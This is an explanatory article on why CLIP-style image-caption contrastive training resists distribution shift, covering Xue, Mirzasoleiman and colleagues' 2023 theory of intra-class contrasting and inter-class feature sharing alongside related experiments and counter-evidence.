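# Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues on why CLIP-style training can resist distribution shift

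## The puzzle of CLIP's robustness, 2021 to 2023

Baharan Mirzasoleiman is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she leads the BigML research group and co-directs the AI Technology Center of UCLA DataX. Most of her work concerns training data, and she describes her main aim as developing rigorous methods for selecting the data that help a model learn efficiently and robustly. Yihao Xue, also at UCLA, studies what a model's internal representations capture and how robust they are when conditions change. Xue lists seven conference papers with Mirzasoleiman between 2022 and 2025.

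In October 2023 the two of them, with Siddharth Joshi and Dang Nguyen, took up a puzzle about CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns from images and their captions. On test images that differ from those in the usual training sets, CLIP keeps far more of its accuracy than ordinary image classifiers do, and researchers had not settled on an explanation. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set out to derive this advantage mathematically in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*.

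### Cows on grass

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In a common example, nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting either the cow's shape or the grass, and the labels don't favor the shape. Researchers call the shape a core feature because it indicates the class wherever the picture comes from. The grass is a spurious feature, since it goes with the class only in the training data, and a classifier that relied on it will fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

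In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off by walking past. A classifier trained on pictures from some of the cameras got 19% of new pictures from those same cameras wrong, and 41% of pictures from cameras it had never seen, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both error rates, to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new cameras. (The images remain in use: *WildIng* (2026) tests wildlife recognition across regions on them.)

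### Learning from captions

Ordinary image classifiers are trained by supervised learning, which adjusts the model until it predicts the class label attached to each training image. CLIP is the best-known model trained with a different method, multimodal contrastive learning, which uses pairs of images and captions. OpenAI trained it on 400 million such pairs gathered from the internet.

CLIP trains on one batch of image-caption pairs at a time. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length, so that images and captions can be compared. CLIP then computes the similarity of every image in the batch to every caption. A batch of N pairs gives an N × N table of scores, with the scores for the true pairs on the diagonal.

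Each row of the table then works like a multiple-choice question: which of these N captions belongs to this image? If s₁₁ is the similarity of image 1 to its own caption, s₁₂ its similarity to caption 2 and so on, the penalty for image 1 is

loss = −log [ exp(s₁₁/τ) / (exp(s₁₁/τ) + exp(s₁₂/τ) + … + exp(s₁ₙ/τ)) ]

where τ is a scaling constant. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. Take a batch of three in which the scaled scores for image 1 are 2, 1 and 0, the first being the true match. The probability is about 0.67 and the loss 0.41. If training moves the scores to 4, 0 and 0, the probability rises to about 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. The columns get the same treatment, with each caption choosing among images. The two encoders shift a little to reduce the total, which pulls matched pairs together and pushes all the others apart, and the process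 repeats with a fresh batch.

CLIP training uses no class labels. If a batch contains two cow photographs with different captions, training pushes the first photograph away from the second caption, just as it would push the photograph away from a caption about a bus.

A user turns the trained model into a classifier by writing a text prompt for each class. OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The model encodes the picture and the prompts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the prompt whose representation is more similar to the picture's determines the label. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for the task. A different list of prompts gives a different classifier. With prompts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, CLIP matched the accuracy of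 the original ResNet-50, a widely used supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Researchers have built several alternative test sets for ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

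Comparing raw scores on these sets is misleading, since a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 78 standard models with ImageNet accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. After a rescaling of the axes the points fell close to a line, and for ImageNetV2 the fit was nearly perfect. So they proposed to measure how far a model lies above the line. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, then

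effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

In their illustration, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose we add a made-up baseline in which standard models at 80% typically score 68% on the shifted set, and those at 90% typically score 80%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +7 points and model B of −4, even though B scores higher on the shifted set.

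The measure can make a model look robust when it has only become worse, because a change that ruins the model's ordinary accuracy also lowers the baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, and say that a useful method should improve both measures.

Little had worked by that standard before CLIP. Across 204 models, the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on more diverse data, and it did not help consistently. Among the more accurate models, the largest gain in effective robustness on freshly collected test sets was about two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

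### What CLIP did in 2021

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP models kept much more accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet than supervised models with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet, including models built specifically for robustness. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 percentage points, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap" between accuracy on the original ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions.

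*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a supervised ResNet-101 scores 77.2% on ImageNet and 39.8% on ImageNet-R, while a CLIP model trained on roughly 200 million public image-caption pairs scores 62.3% and 72.9%. ImageNet-R covers just 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes it easier for both models. On ImageNetV2 the ResNet still leads, 65.6% to 54.2%, but judging robustness there requires comparing CLIP with a supervised model that also scores about 62% on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later found CLIP's robustness advantage on natural shifts but generally not on its other tests.

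A second, odder finding came when OpenAI trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image representations, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy across seven shifted datasets did not improve. A model that gains that much on ImageNet should also do better on shifted images, so its effective robustness had fallen. OpenAI had kept the same image encoder and changed only the last step, from representation to class, which was now learned from labels instead of set by prompts.

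OpenAI conjectured that benchmark-trained models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its score there is a fairer guide to its score elsewhere. This fits the result with the added classifier. But the conjecture covers only what goes wrong in the supervised models, not what CLIP learns in place of their shortcuts. Another OpenAI result points to the training data. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, which OpenAI attributed to poor generalization to images that its training set did not cover.

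### Images or captions?

CLIP and a supervised ResNet differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the cause of CLIP's robustness. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which still uses CLIP as an example of zero-shot classification, says to treat such a comparison as one between two whole systems.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size based on earlier work, which had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy under distribution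 shift.

For the captions they built a new dataset. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They could then train a CLIP model on the captions and a conventional classifier on the labels, with identical images and nearly identical image encoders. The CLIP model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, against 48.7% for the classifier, so the fairer comparison is with a classifier given less data. One trained on 30% of the images scored 29.3%:

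| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, all images | Classifier, 30% of images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 6.0 |

The captions gave no benefit apart from a small lead on ObjectNet. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy to as much as 38.3%, but the results still fell on the same line.

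Fang and colleagues then ran the reverse test on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first trained a comparison model on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs two altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify, using the 11% of images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. CLIP scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% across the shifted sets. The comparison model, which had no language model, scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar.

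The remaining candidate explanations also failed. More than a hundred variations of the prompts, some padded with random words, raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images without captions gave little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage, and that captions help indirectly, by removing the need to label such a varied collection.

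This is strong evidence that captions are neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. But in both experiments, the models trained on ImageNet's images lacked robustness and the models trained on other images had it. The results therefore don't show whether robustness came from the diversity of the training images or only from their distance from ImageNet, which is the subject of OpenAI's exam analogy. The captions also came from Flickr, where the caption of a photograph of a payphone may begin "A Phone Call at Night", and richer descriptions might have contributed more to robustness.

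### When captions help

Two months later, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) showed how much the wording matters. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, they compared CLIP with SimCLR after matching the image encoder, the images and the random image alterations, so the main remaining difference was whether each image was paired with a caption or with another version of itself. To judge each model, they froze its image encoder, trained a simple classifier on top for each of a range of recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

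On COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with careful descriptions written by paid annotators, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Each COCO image has five captions, and drawing one at random each time raised CLIP to 61.3%. On 100,000 Flickr images with their original text, CLIP fell to 34.7% while SimCLR stayed at 55.5%. Santurkar and colleagues then kept the Flickr images but replaced their text with captions from BLIP, an automatic captioning model. CLIP rose to 54.8% with one caption per image and 58.8% with five.

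COCO captions describe the image, while Flickr text tends to add context, because people who post a photograph rarely restate what anyone can see in it. The researchers estimated that one COCO image-caption pair was worth five from Flickr. Consistency mattered too, as artificial captions that named every object, always by the same word, gave 59.2%, compared with 56.6% for captions that left objects out and switched between synonyms. More data could make up for some of this. With 500,000 Flickr pairs, CLIP overtook SimCLR, which did not catch up when given more images.

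None of this contradicts Fang and colleagues, who measured something different. Santurkar and colleagues tested how well representations transfer to new tasks with the help of labels, and training on labels reduces CLIP's robustness. But their result does affect how much to trust the Flickr experiments, which used the kind of captions that teach CLIP least.

### The missing theory

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out which representations guarantee robustness when the images change but the right answer for any given image does not. Such a representation must allow a single classifier to do well in both the old and the new setting, and images from the two settings must cover the same range of representations, so that the classifier never meets one outside the range it was trained on. Based on this analysis, they attributed CLIP's robustness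 to its large and varied training data, but they did not analyze the training process to see whether captions lead to such representations and labels do not.

Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, analysed the training process for simplified linear encoders. They showed that each step amounts to extracting the strongest patterns from a cross-covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature. They proved robustness to wrongly matched pairs in the training data, such as a cow with a caption about a bus, but did not address distribution shift, such as cows appearing on beaches.

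So nobody had explained why a classifier trained on captions would depend less on the grass than one trained on labels for the same images. If Fang and colleagues were right, there was little to explain. Xue and colleagues thought there was a difference to explain, and traced it to two mechanisms, the contrast between pairs within a class and the sharing of captioned details across classes.

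## The October 2023 theory and its two mechanisms

Xue and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which an image and its caption are generated from the same short list of numbers. Each number measures one hidden feature, such as how much the animal looks like a cow or how grassy the ground is. One fixed matrix turns the list into pixels and another turns it into text, with some random noise added to both. In the basic version, the caption mentions everything in the picture. The researchers drop this assumption in separate theorems about captions.

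Both encoders are linear, so each only multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights. The loss is also simpler than CLIP's, with no logarithm or exponentials. It is the average amount by which mismatched pairs outscore matched ones, plus a penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Nakada and colleagues had used the same loss earlier in 2023.

### From training data to similarity scores

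With these simplifications it is possible to write down exactly what training produces. Let M be the matrix that combines the two encoders, so that the similarity of an image x and a text t is xᵀMt. The loss then becomes

loss = −Σ SᵢⱼMᵢⱼ + (ρ/2) Σ Mᵢⱼ²

where S is the cross-covariance matrix of the training images and captions, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. Each entry of M contributes −sm + ρm²/2, which is smallest at m = s/ρ. So, provided the representations have enough dimensions, training simply copies the covariances into the model, divided by a constant.

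Translated from pixels and words back to hidden features, this is the paper's Lemma 3.2:

similarity ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (feature i in the image) × (feature j in the text)

Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature i in the training images varies together with feature j in their captions. If cows and grass usually appear together, the grass–cow entry is positive, and the model scores a picture of an empty meadow as somewhat similar to a text about a cow. Robustness depends on how large the cow–cow entry is compared with the grass–cow entry.

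Xue and colleagues define the prompt for a class as the average feature list of that class in the real world, where the spurious feature has no connection to the class. Grass and its absence cancel out, so "a photo of a cow" represents only the cow. This is a fair description of real prompts, which name the class without mentioning a background, but it helps CLIP in the calculations that follow.

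### Contrast within a class

The mechanism Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting appears in a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features. The core feature equals y plus random variation with variance σ², because cows differ in shape and color. The spurious feature equals +1 or −1 with very little variation, because grass is mostly a plain green surface. This feature agrees with the class with probability p, close to 1, in training, but only half the time in the test data.

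The core–core entry of the cross-covariance is then 1 + σ², and the core–spurious entry is 2p − 1. Since the prompt contains only the core feature, an image's score for class +1 is

score = (1 + σ²) × core + (2p − 1) × spurious

The score for class −1 is the same number with its sign reversed, so the model picks class +1 whenever the sum is positive.

When σ² = 1 and p is very close to 1, the core feature gets weight 2 and the spurious feature gets weight 1. For a conflict example of class +1, such as a cow on a beach, the average score is 2 − 1 = 1. Within each class, the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, which its weight doubles to 2, so the average score is half a standard deviation above zero and the model is right about 69% of the time. When the background agrees with the class, the average score is 3, or one and a half standard deviations above zero, and the model is right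 93% of the time. Overall accuracy on the test data is about 81%. No classifier could exceed about 84%, because 16% of the images have a core value on the wrong side of zero.

The extra weight on the core feature comes from the variance term, which arises from contrasting pairs within a class. Suppose a batch contains a brown cow and a spotted cow, both on grass. Matching each photograph to its own caption lowers the loss, and since both pictures have grass, only features that differ between the cows help. With class labels, both photographs have the same right answer, so telling them apart doesn't lower the loss. Without the variance term, the core and spurious features would both have weight 1, and accuracy on conflict examples would be 50%.

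This benefit is limited because the variation that raises the weight of the core feature also makes it a noisier predictor of the class. With near-perfect spurious correlation, the average score of a conflict example is σ/(1 + σ²) standard deviations above zero, which is largest at σ = 1, so the worked case is the best case. At a variance of 4, accuracy on conflict examples is about 66%, although the highest accuracy any classifier could reach has also dropped, to 69%.

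### The supervised comparison

For supervised learning, Xue and colleagues rely on a theorem from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The theorem concerns linear classifiers with many more weights than training images. Such a classifier can in effect memorize every training image, using the random noise in each one to push it to the correct side of the decision boundary.

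Memorizing examples takes larger weights, and gradient descent leads to the separating solution with the smallest weights. A classifier based on the cow would have to memorize the 16% of training images whose core value is on the wrong side, while one based on the grass has to memorize only the rare conflict examples. Training therefore ends up close to the grass-based classifier. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on two image datasets, making a model larger could also worsen its errors on the minority group. Discarding some of the majority examples fixed this, but counting minority examples more heavily in the loss did not.

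Under their bound, a supervised model's accuracy on conflict examples is at most 1/3. These examples make up half the test data, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 2/3 even if the model classifies the other half perfectly.

| Accuracy in the worked case | Contrastive, zero-shot | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Test images like the training images | about 93% | at least 99.4% |
| Shifted test images, all | about 81% | at most 67% |
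| Shifted test images, conflict examples | about 69% | at most 33% |

The top row comes from an appendix in which Xue and colleagues check whether the contrastive model is simply a better classifier overall, and find that it is worse. The supervised classifier puts at least 1.5 times as much weight on the spurious feature as on the core feature, which helps as long as the two agree. The contrastive model puts half as much weight on the spurious feature, so it scores about six points lower on familiar images and at least fourteen points higher on shifted ones. The gain therefore counts as effective robustness. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for supervised regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

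The supervised bound covers a rather extreme case. It requires at least 100 conflict examples, making up at most 1 in 2,001 training images, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 images. A dataset in which one cow in fifty stands on a beach falls outside the bound. The contrastive result holds for any p between 1/2 and 1, so for looser correlations the theory has a guarantee for contrastive training but no supervised bound to compare it with.

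The prompt accounts for part of the advantage. If it described the average training cow, including the grass, the weights on the core and spurious features would be 3 and 2, and accuracy on conflict examples would fall from 69% to 63%. Xue and colleagues argue that replacing the prompts with a classifier trained on labels is even worse, because that step is supervised learning and has the same weakness. This would explain why CLIP lost effective robustness when OpenAI added a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

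### Sharing details across classes

Unlike intra-class contrasting, inter-class feature sharing doesn't need the core feature to vary more than the spurious one. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background, with no green, and the captions mention them. A supervised classifier gets only the label "wolf" for those pictures, which carries no information about the tree. A contrastive model gets an image that shows a tree and a caption that mentions it, which raises the tree–tree entry of the cross-covariance without raising the green–tree entry.

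The formal version has 2m classes in m pairs. Each pair has its own core feature, equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its own spurious feature of size α, which can be much larger than 1. In the training data the spurious feature always has the same sign as the core feature, but in the test data its sign is random. Every image also contains weaker traces of all the other pairs, with their core features at ±β and their spurious features at ±βα, where β is less than 1. The signs of these traces are independent of each other, as with the bare and leafy trees behind the wolves.

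For the prompt of any given class, the core feature then has a weight proportional to

A = 1 + (m − 1)β²

and the spurious feature has a weight proportional to α. The 1 in A comes from images of the pair itself, and (m − 1)β² comes from the traces in all the other images. Those traces add nothing to the spurious weight because their signs are independent and cancel out.

Now take a test image whose spurious feature has the misleading sign. Its similarity to the correct prompt is A − α², with one α from the weight and the other from the size of the feature in the image. Its similarity to the opposite class of the same pair is −(A − α²). A class from another pair can do no better than β(A + α²), which happens when both of its traces point the same way. The correct prompt wins if

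A − α² > β(A + α²)

or, rearranged,

1 + (m − 1)β² > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β)

This is the condition in Theorem 4.8, and when it holds, the model classifies every test image correctly. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, the right-hand side is 200, so m must exceed 1,792. Supervised accuracy in the same setting is at most about 55%, which Xue and colleagues round up to 60%. This is because gradient descent again leads to small weights, and a feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight. Both methods score 100% on images like the training images.

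Having more than 1,792 pairs requires at least 3,586 classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. No value of β brings the requirement below about 1,100 pairs. The result is also nearly all or nothing. Below the threshold, almost every image with a misleading spurious feature is misclassified, because among so many other classes at least one will have its traces in the worst arrangement.

The number of classes the theorem needs is plausible, since CLIP's 400 million captions surely mention thousands of different things. Its assumption that every image contains a trace of every other pair, and that every caption mentions all of them, is harder to accept. Real captions name a few things, which makes the sum (m − 1)β² much smaller. The proof also assumes that the training set contains every possible combination of features. At 1,793 pairs that would take more than 2³⁵⁸⁴ images, though Xue and colleagues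 write that the conclusion extends to sufficiently large samples with high probability. The theorem does establish that captioned details from other classes can break a spurious correlation that is perfect within a class, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how often that happens in practice.

### Stronger backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported experiments on animal photographs. They also changed one assumption in the two-class model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Xue and colleagues had given the core and spurious features the same average size, 1. Wang and colleagues let the spurious feature have average size μ, because a background can take up much more of a photograph than the animal does.

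The size enters twice. It multiplies the core–spurious covariance, which becomes μ(2p − 1), and it multiplies the feature in the test image. The average score of a conflict example is therefore

1 + σ² − (2p − 1)μ²

In the worked case this is 2 − μ², again with a standard deviation of 2:

| Average size of the spurious feature, μ | Accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.41 | 50% |
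| 1.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 16% |

A background only one and a half times as strong as the animal is enough to push the model below chance.

These figures come from calculating the covariance directly. Wang and colleagues' printed proof uses 2μp − 1 for the covariance instead of μ(2p − 1), and gives the test image a spurious feature of size 1 instead of μ. At μ = 2, their formula would give an accuracy of about 31%. Their stated condition for failure, μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, requires μ to be at least 1.5 in the worked case, which is slightly stricter than necessary. Correcting these slips strengthens their conclusion.

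But they proved only that CLIP-style training can fail. They present the result as a reason to think that the CLIP objective offers no additional robustness over supervised learning, yet their theorem contains no bound for supervised learning. A larger spurious feature probably hurts a supervised classifier too, because the classifier can separate the training images with an even smaller weight on that feature. At μ = 1.5, the contrastive model's 45% would still beat the one-third limit that applies to supervised learning at μ = 1. These theorems don't settle which method does better at μ = 2.

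The two papers conflict less than they appear to. In both of Xue and colleagues' models, CLIP is robust only if the core feature's covariance with itself outweighs a term that grows with the square of the spurious feature's size. Variation within a class adds σ² to that covariance, which is enough when the background is as strong as the animal but not when it is twice as strong. Details from other classes add (m − 1)β², which can overcome a spurious feature of size 10 if there are enough of them. So if backgrounds in real photographs are strong, most of CLIP's robustness would have to come from feature sharing, whose assumptions are less realistic.

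### Linear encoders and later theory

All of these results depend on linear encoders and the simplified loss. Real encoders are deep networks, and CLIP's actual loss gives more weight to the wrong captions that the model scores as most similar to the image, while the linear loss weights all wrong captions equally. Xue and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that the linear loss behaves much like the usual contrastive losses, and they test their conclusions experimentally on non-linear models.

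Later theory has removed some of the simplifications. Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, analyzed the training of a non-linear ReLU network on data made of signal and noise. They found that the signal-to-noise ratio determines how well the learned features carry over to later tasks, and that training on two kinds of data, such as images and text, can produce better features than training on one. This supports the idea that captions affect which image features a model learns, in a setting where training doesn't just copy a covariance table. However, they compared multimodal contrastive learning with contrastive learning on a single kind of data, so their result doesn't show how it compares with supervised learning.

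Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, object to this style of analysis because, they write, linear encoders and data built from a few shared factors are both far from how CLIP works in practice. They analyse the real contrastive loss, with the scaling constant τ learned during training as in CLIP, and allow the encoders to be almost any function. They prove that the best encoders keep all the information the two kinds of data share and use no more dimensions than that information requires. In their illustration, each kind of data had 20 dimensions, only two of which were shared. The researchers gave the representations three dimensions, and the trained networks used two.

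For the cow example, this result is less reassuring than the linear theory. An image and a full caption share both the cow and the grass, so the best encoders would keep both. A representation that contains the cow makes robust classification possible, but the zero-shot answer still depends on how much each feature counts in the similarity score. The linear theory determines these weights, and their ratio is 2 to 1 in the worked case. Gui and colleagues' theorem does not determine the ratio, and it concerns data like the training data, so experiments have to settle whether a feature's variance raises its weight in a real CLIP model.

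## Captions, experiments and counter-evidence, 2023 to 2026

If the covariance between image and caption features determines what CLIP learns, then a detail missing from the captions cannot strengthen the matching image feature. Xue and colleagues formalized this in two theorems, one for each of their data models, and then ran experiments.

### What a caption has to mention

In the two-class model, suppose every caption names the animal, but only a fraction π of captions describe how this particular cow looks. The rest treat all cows alike. The core–core entry of the cross-covariance is then 1 + πσ² instead of 1 + σ², and in the worked case the score becomes

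score = (1 + π) × core + 1 × spurious

| Captions that describe the individual cow | Accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 63% |
| All | 69% |

This is Theorem 5.2. (Its printed formula has π² where the direct calculation gives π. That would lower the middle figure to 58% and leave the other two unchanged.)

Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference, because it affects only the entry linking grass in images to grass in captions. The prompt "a photo of a cow" doesn't mention grass, so that entry drops out of the score.

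In Xue and colleagues' two-class model, training on captions with no detail still gives 50% accuracy on conflict examples, while the supervised limit in the same setting is one third. This doesn't quite support their statement that captions identical to class labels bring no gain in robustness. Caption detail can't explain the difference, which comes from the contrastive loss. That loss averages over the whole training set, whereas supervised training continues until the classifier has memorized the exceptions.

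In the many-class model, each caption names the image's own class and mentions every other feature with probability π. The quantity A from the earlier condition becomes 1 + π(m − 1)β², and nothing else changes. Theorem 5.4 follows: the model classifies every test image correctly if

π > [α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1] / [(m − 1)β²]

and at most half of them if π is below that threshold. When captions are mere labels, π is zero and the model fails.

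With α = 10 and β = 1/3, the threshold is 1,791/(m − 1). For 17,911 pairs of classes, a caption needs to mention any particular background feature a tenth of the time, so an average caption has to mention 1,791 of the 17,910 core features. Adding classes lowers the required probability but not the required number of mentions. Even when the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature, an average caption has to mention at least eight core features from other classes. The theorem gets the direction of the effect right, but ordinary captions mention far fewer features than it requires.

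In 2024 Siddharth Joshi, Mirzasoleiman and others also used the cross-covariance to select training data, looking for a smaller set of image-caption pairs that preserves the cross-covariance of the full set.

### Colored digits

The first experiment involved telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training set, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, with three shades of each color. Each test image had one of the six shades at random. The digit was therefore the core feature and the background color was the spurious one.

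Each caption was a list of 200 numbers instead of a sentence. One number represented the digit, another represented the color, and the researchers added a little noise. A detailed caption contained the value for the exact digit or shade, and a vague one contained the average for its group. The image encoder was a small non-linear network and the loss was close to CLIP's, so the experiment avoided two of the theory's simplifications.

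The results matched Theorem 5.2. When enough captions specified the digit, the contrastive model beat the supervised one on the shifted images. Its accuracy fell considerably as captions lost that detail, but losing detail about the shade hardly mattered. The supervised model was still better on images like those in training, so the contrastive model's advantage was in robustness, not general accuracy.

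The contrastive model got more information in this comparison, though, because detailed captions distinguish all ten digits, while the supervised model got only two labels. A supervised model trained on ten labels would have shown how much of the gain came from contrastive training and how much from the extra information about digits.

### Photographs

For a more realistic test, Xue and colleagues used COCO and Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. From Conceptual Captions, they kept 296,801 images whose machine-generated labels fell in 316 ImageNet classes, and trained on 70% of them. They froze OpenAI's trained CLIP encoders and trained a three-layer network on top of each. For the supervised model, they trained the same kind of network with labels on the same frozen image encoder. They varied the width of the networks from 16 to 8,192 units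 to compare models across a range of accuracies. Accuracy under shift was the average over six test sets: ImageNet itself, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

When accuracy on ordinary images was equal, the contrastive networks did better on shifted images. This held for both datasets and, on Conceptual Captions, for four image encoders. Replacing the captions with labels reduced the advantage.

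But the contrastive networks were also less accurate than the supervised ones on ordinary images, and only about as accurate on the shifted sets. So effective robustness rose, but there was little sign of the gain in relative robustness that Taori and colleagues also ask for. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with larger datasets, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

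Both methods started from CLIP's frozen image features, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether training on captions produces robust features in the first place. It shows that captions preserve more of that robustness than labels do when someone trains new layers on top, which fits OpenAI's 2021 result with the added classifier. Starting from pretrained encoders probably also favors the contrastive networks, since the two encoders already match each other.

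To test intra-class contrasting, the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer pushed an image away from the captions of other images in its class. This had no evident effect in the small networks, which they attributed to the networks' limited capacity. They then trained full CLIP models from scratch on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the data, and found that removing the same-class contrasts reduced robustness.

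This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's encoders. But the change also leaves each image with fewer wrong captions to contrast with. Dropping an equal number of random pairs would show whether it matters that the pairs come from the same class.

Wang and colleagues got a negative result from a similar test. They built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes on colored backgrounds. Each class appears on its own color in 80% of training images and on other colors in the test. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on it with the CLIP loss, using some captions that named only the object and others that also named the background color. Neither kind of caption gave this method a meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and an idealized text encoder didn't help.

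Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the CLIP objective adds no robustness. The result does count against the view that the loss is enough by itself. But neither caption describes how objects of the same class differ, which is the detail that matters in Theorem 5.2. Naming the background shouldn't help, according to that theorem. A fair test of the theory would need captions that describe those differences.

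### Familiar styles

Several of these test sets may not be much of a shift for CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public dataset that researchers use to reproduce CLIP, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. The researchers removed the 8.3 million training images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image is, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%.

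So near-duplicates explain little of CLIP's lead, but other sketches stayed in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that separates natural images from renditions such as sketches and paintings. With it, they found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of a training set from the earlier study that was supposed to be free of close matches to the test sets, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch therefore comes from training on those styles. This supports Fang and colleagues' emphasis on the data, but it isn't evidence about backgrounds such as grass.

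Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the styles deliberately while keeping the size of the training set comparable. They started from photographs, among them the ImageNet images for which Fang and colleagues had recovered captions, and added clip art, paintings, drawings and infographics. The test used sketches of a fixed group of classes:

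| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes on the list of possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of things not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of things not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Kempf and colleagues suggest an explanation for the second row. If only some of the classes the model must choose between appear as sketches in training, it can learn that every sketch shows one of the sketched classes, which is a spurious correlation. Sketches of things outside the set of possible answers don't create this problem. The gain from them resembles the effect of inter-class feature sharing, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that mechanism.

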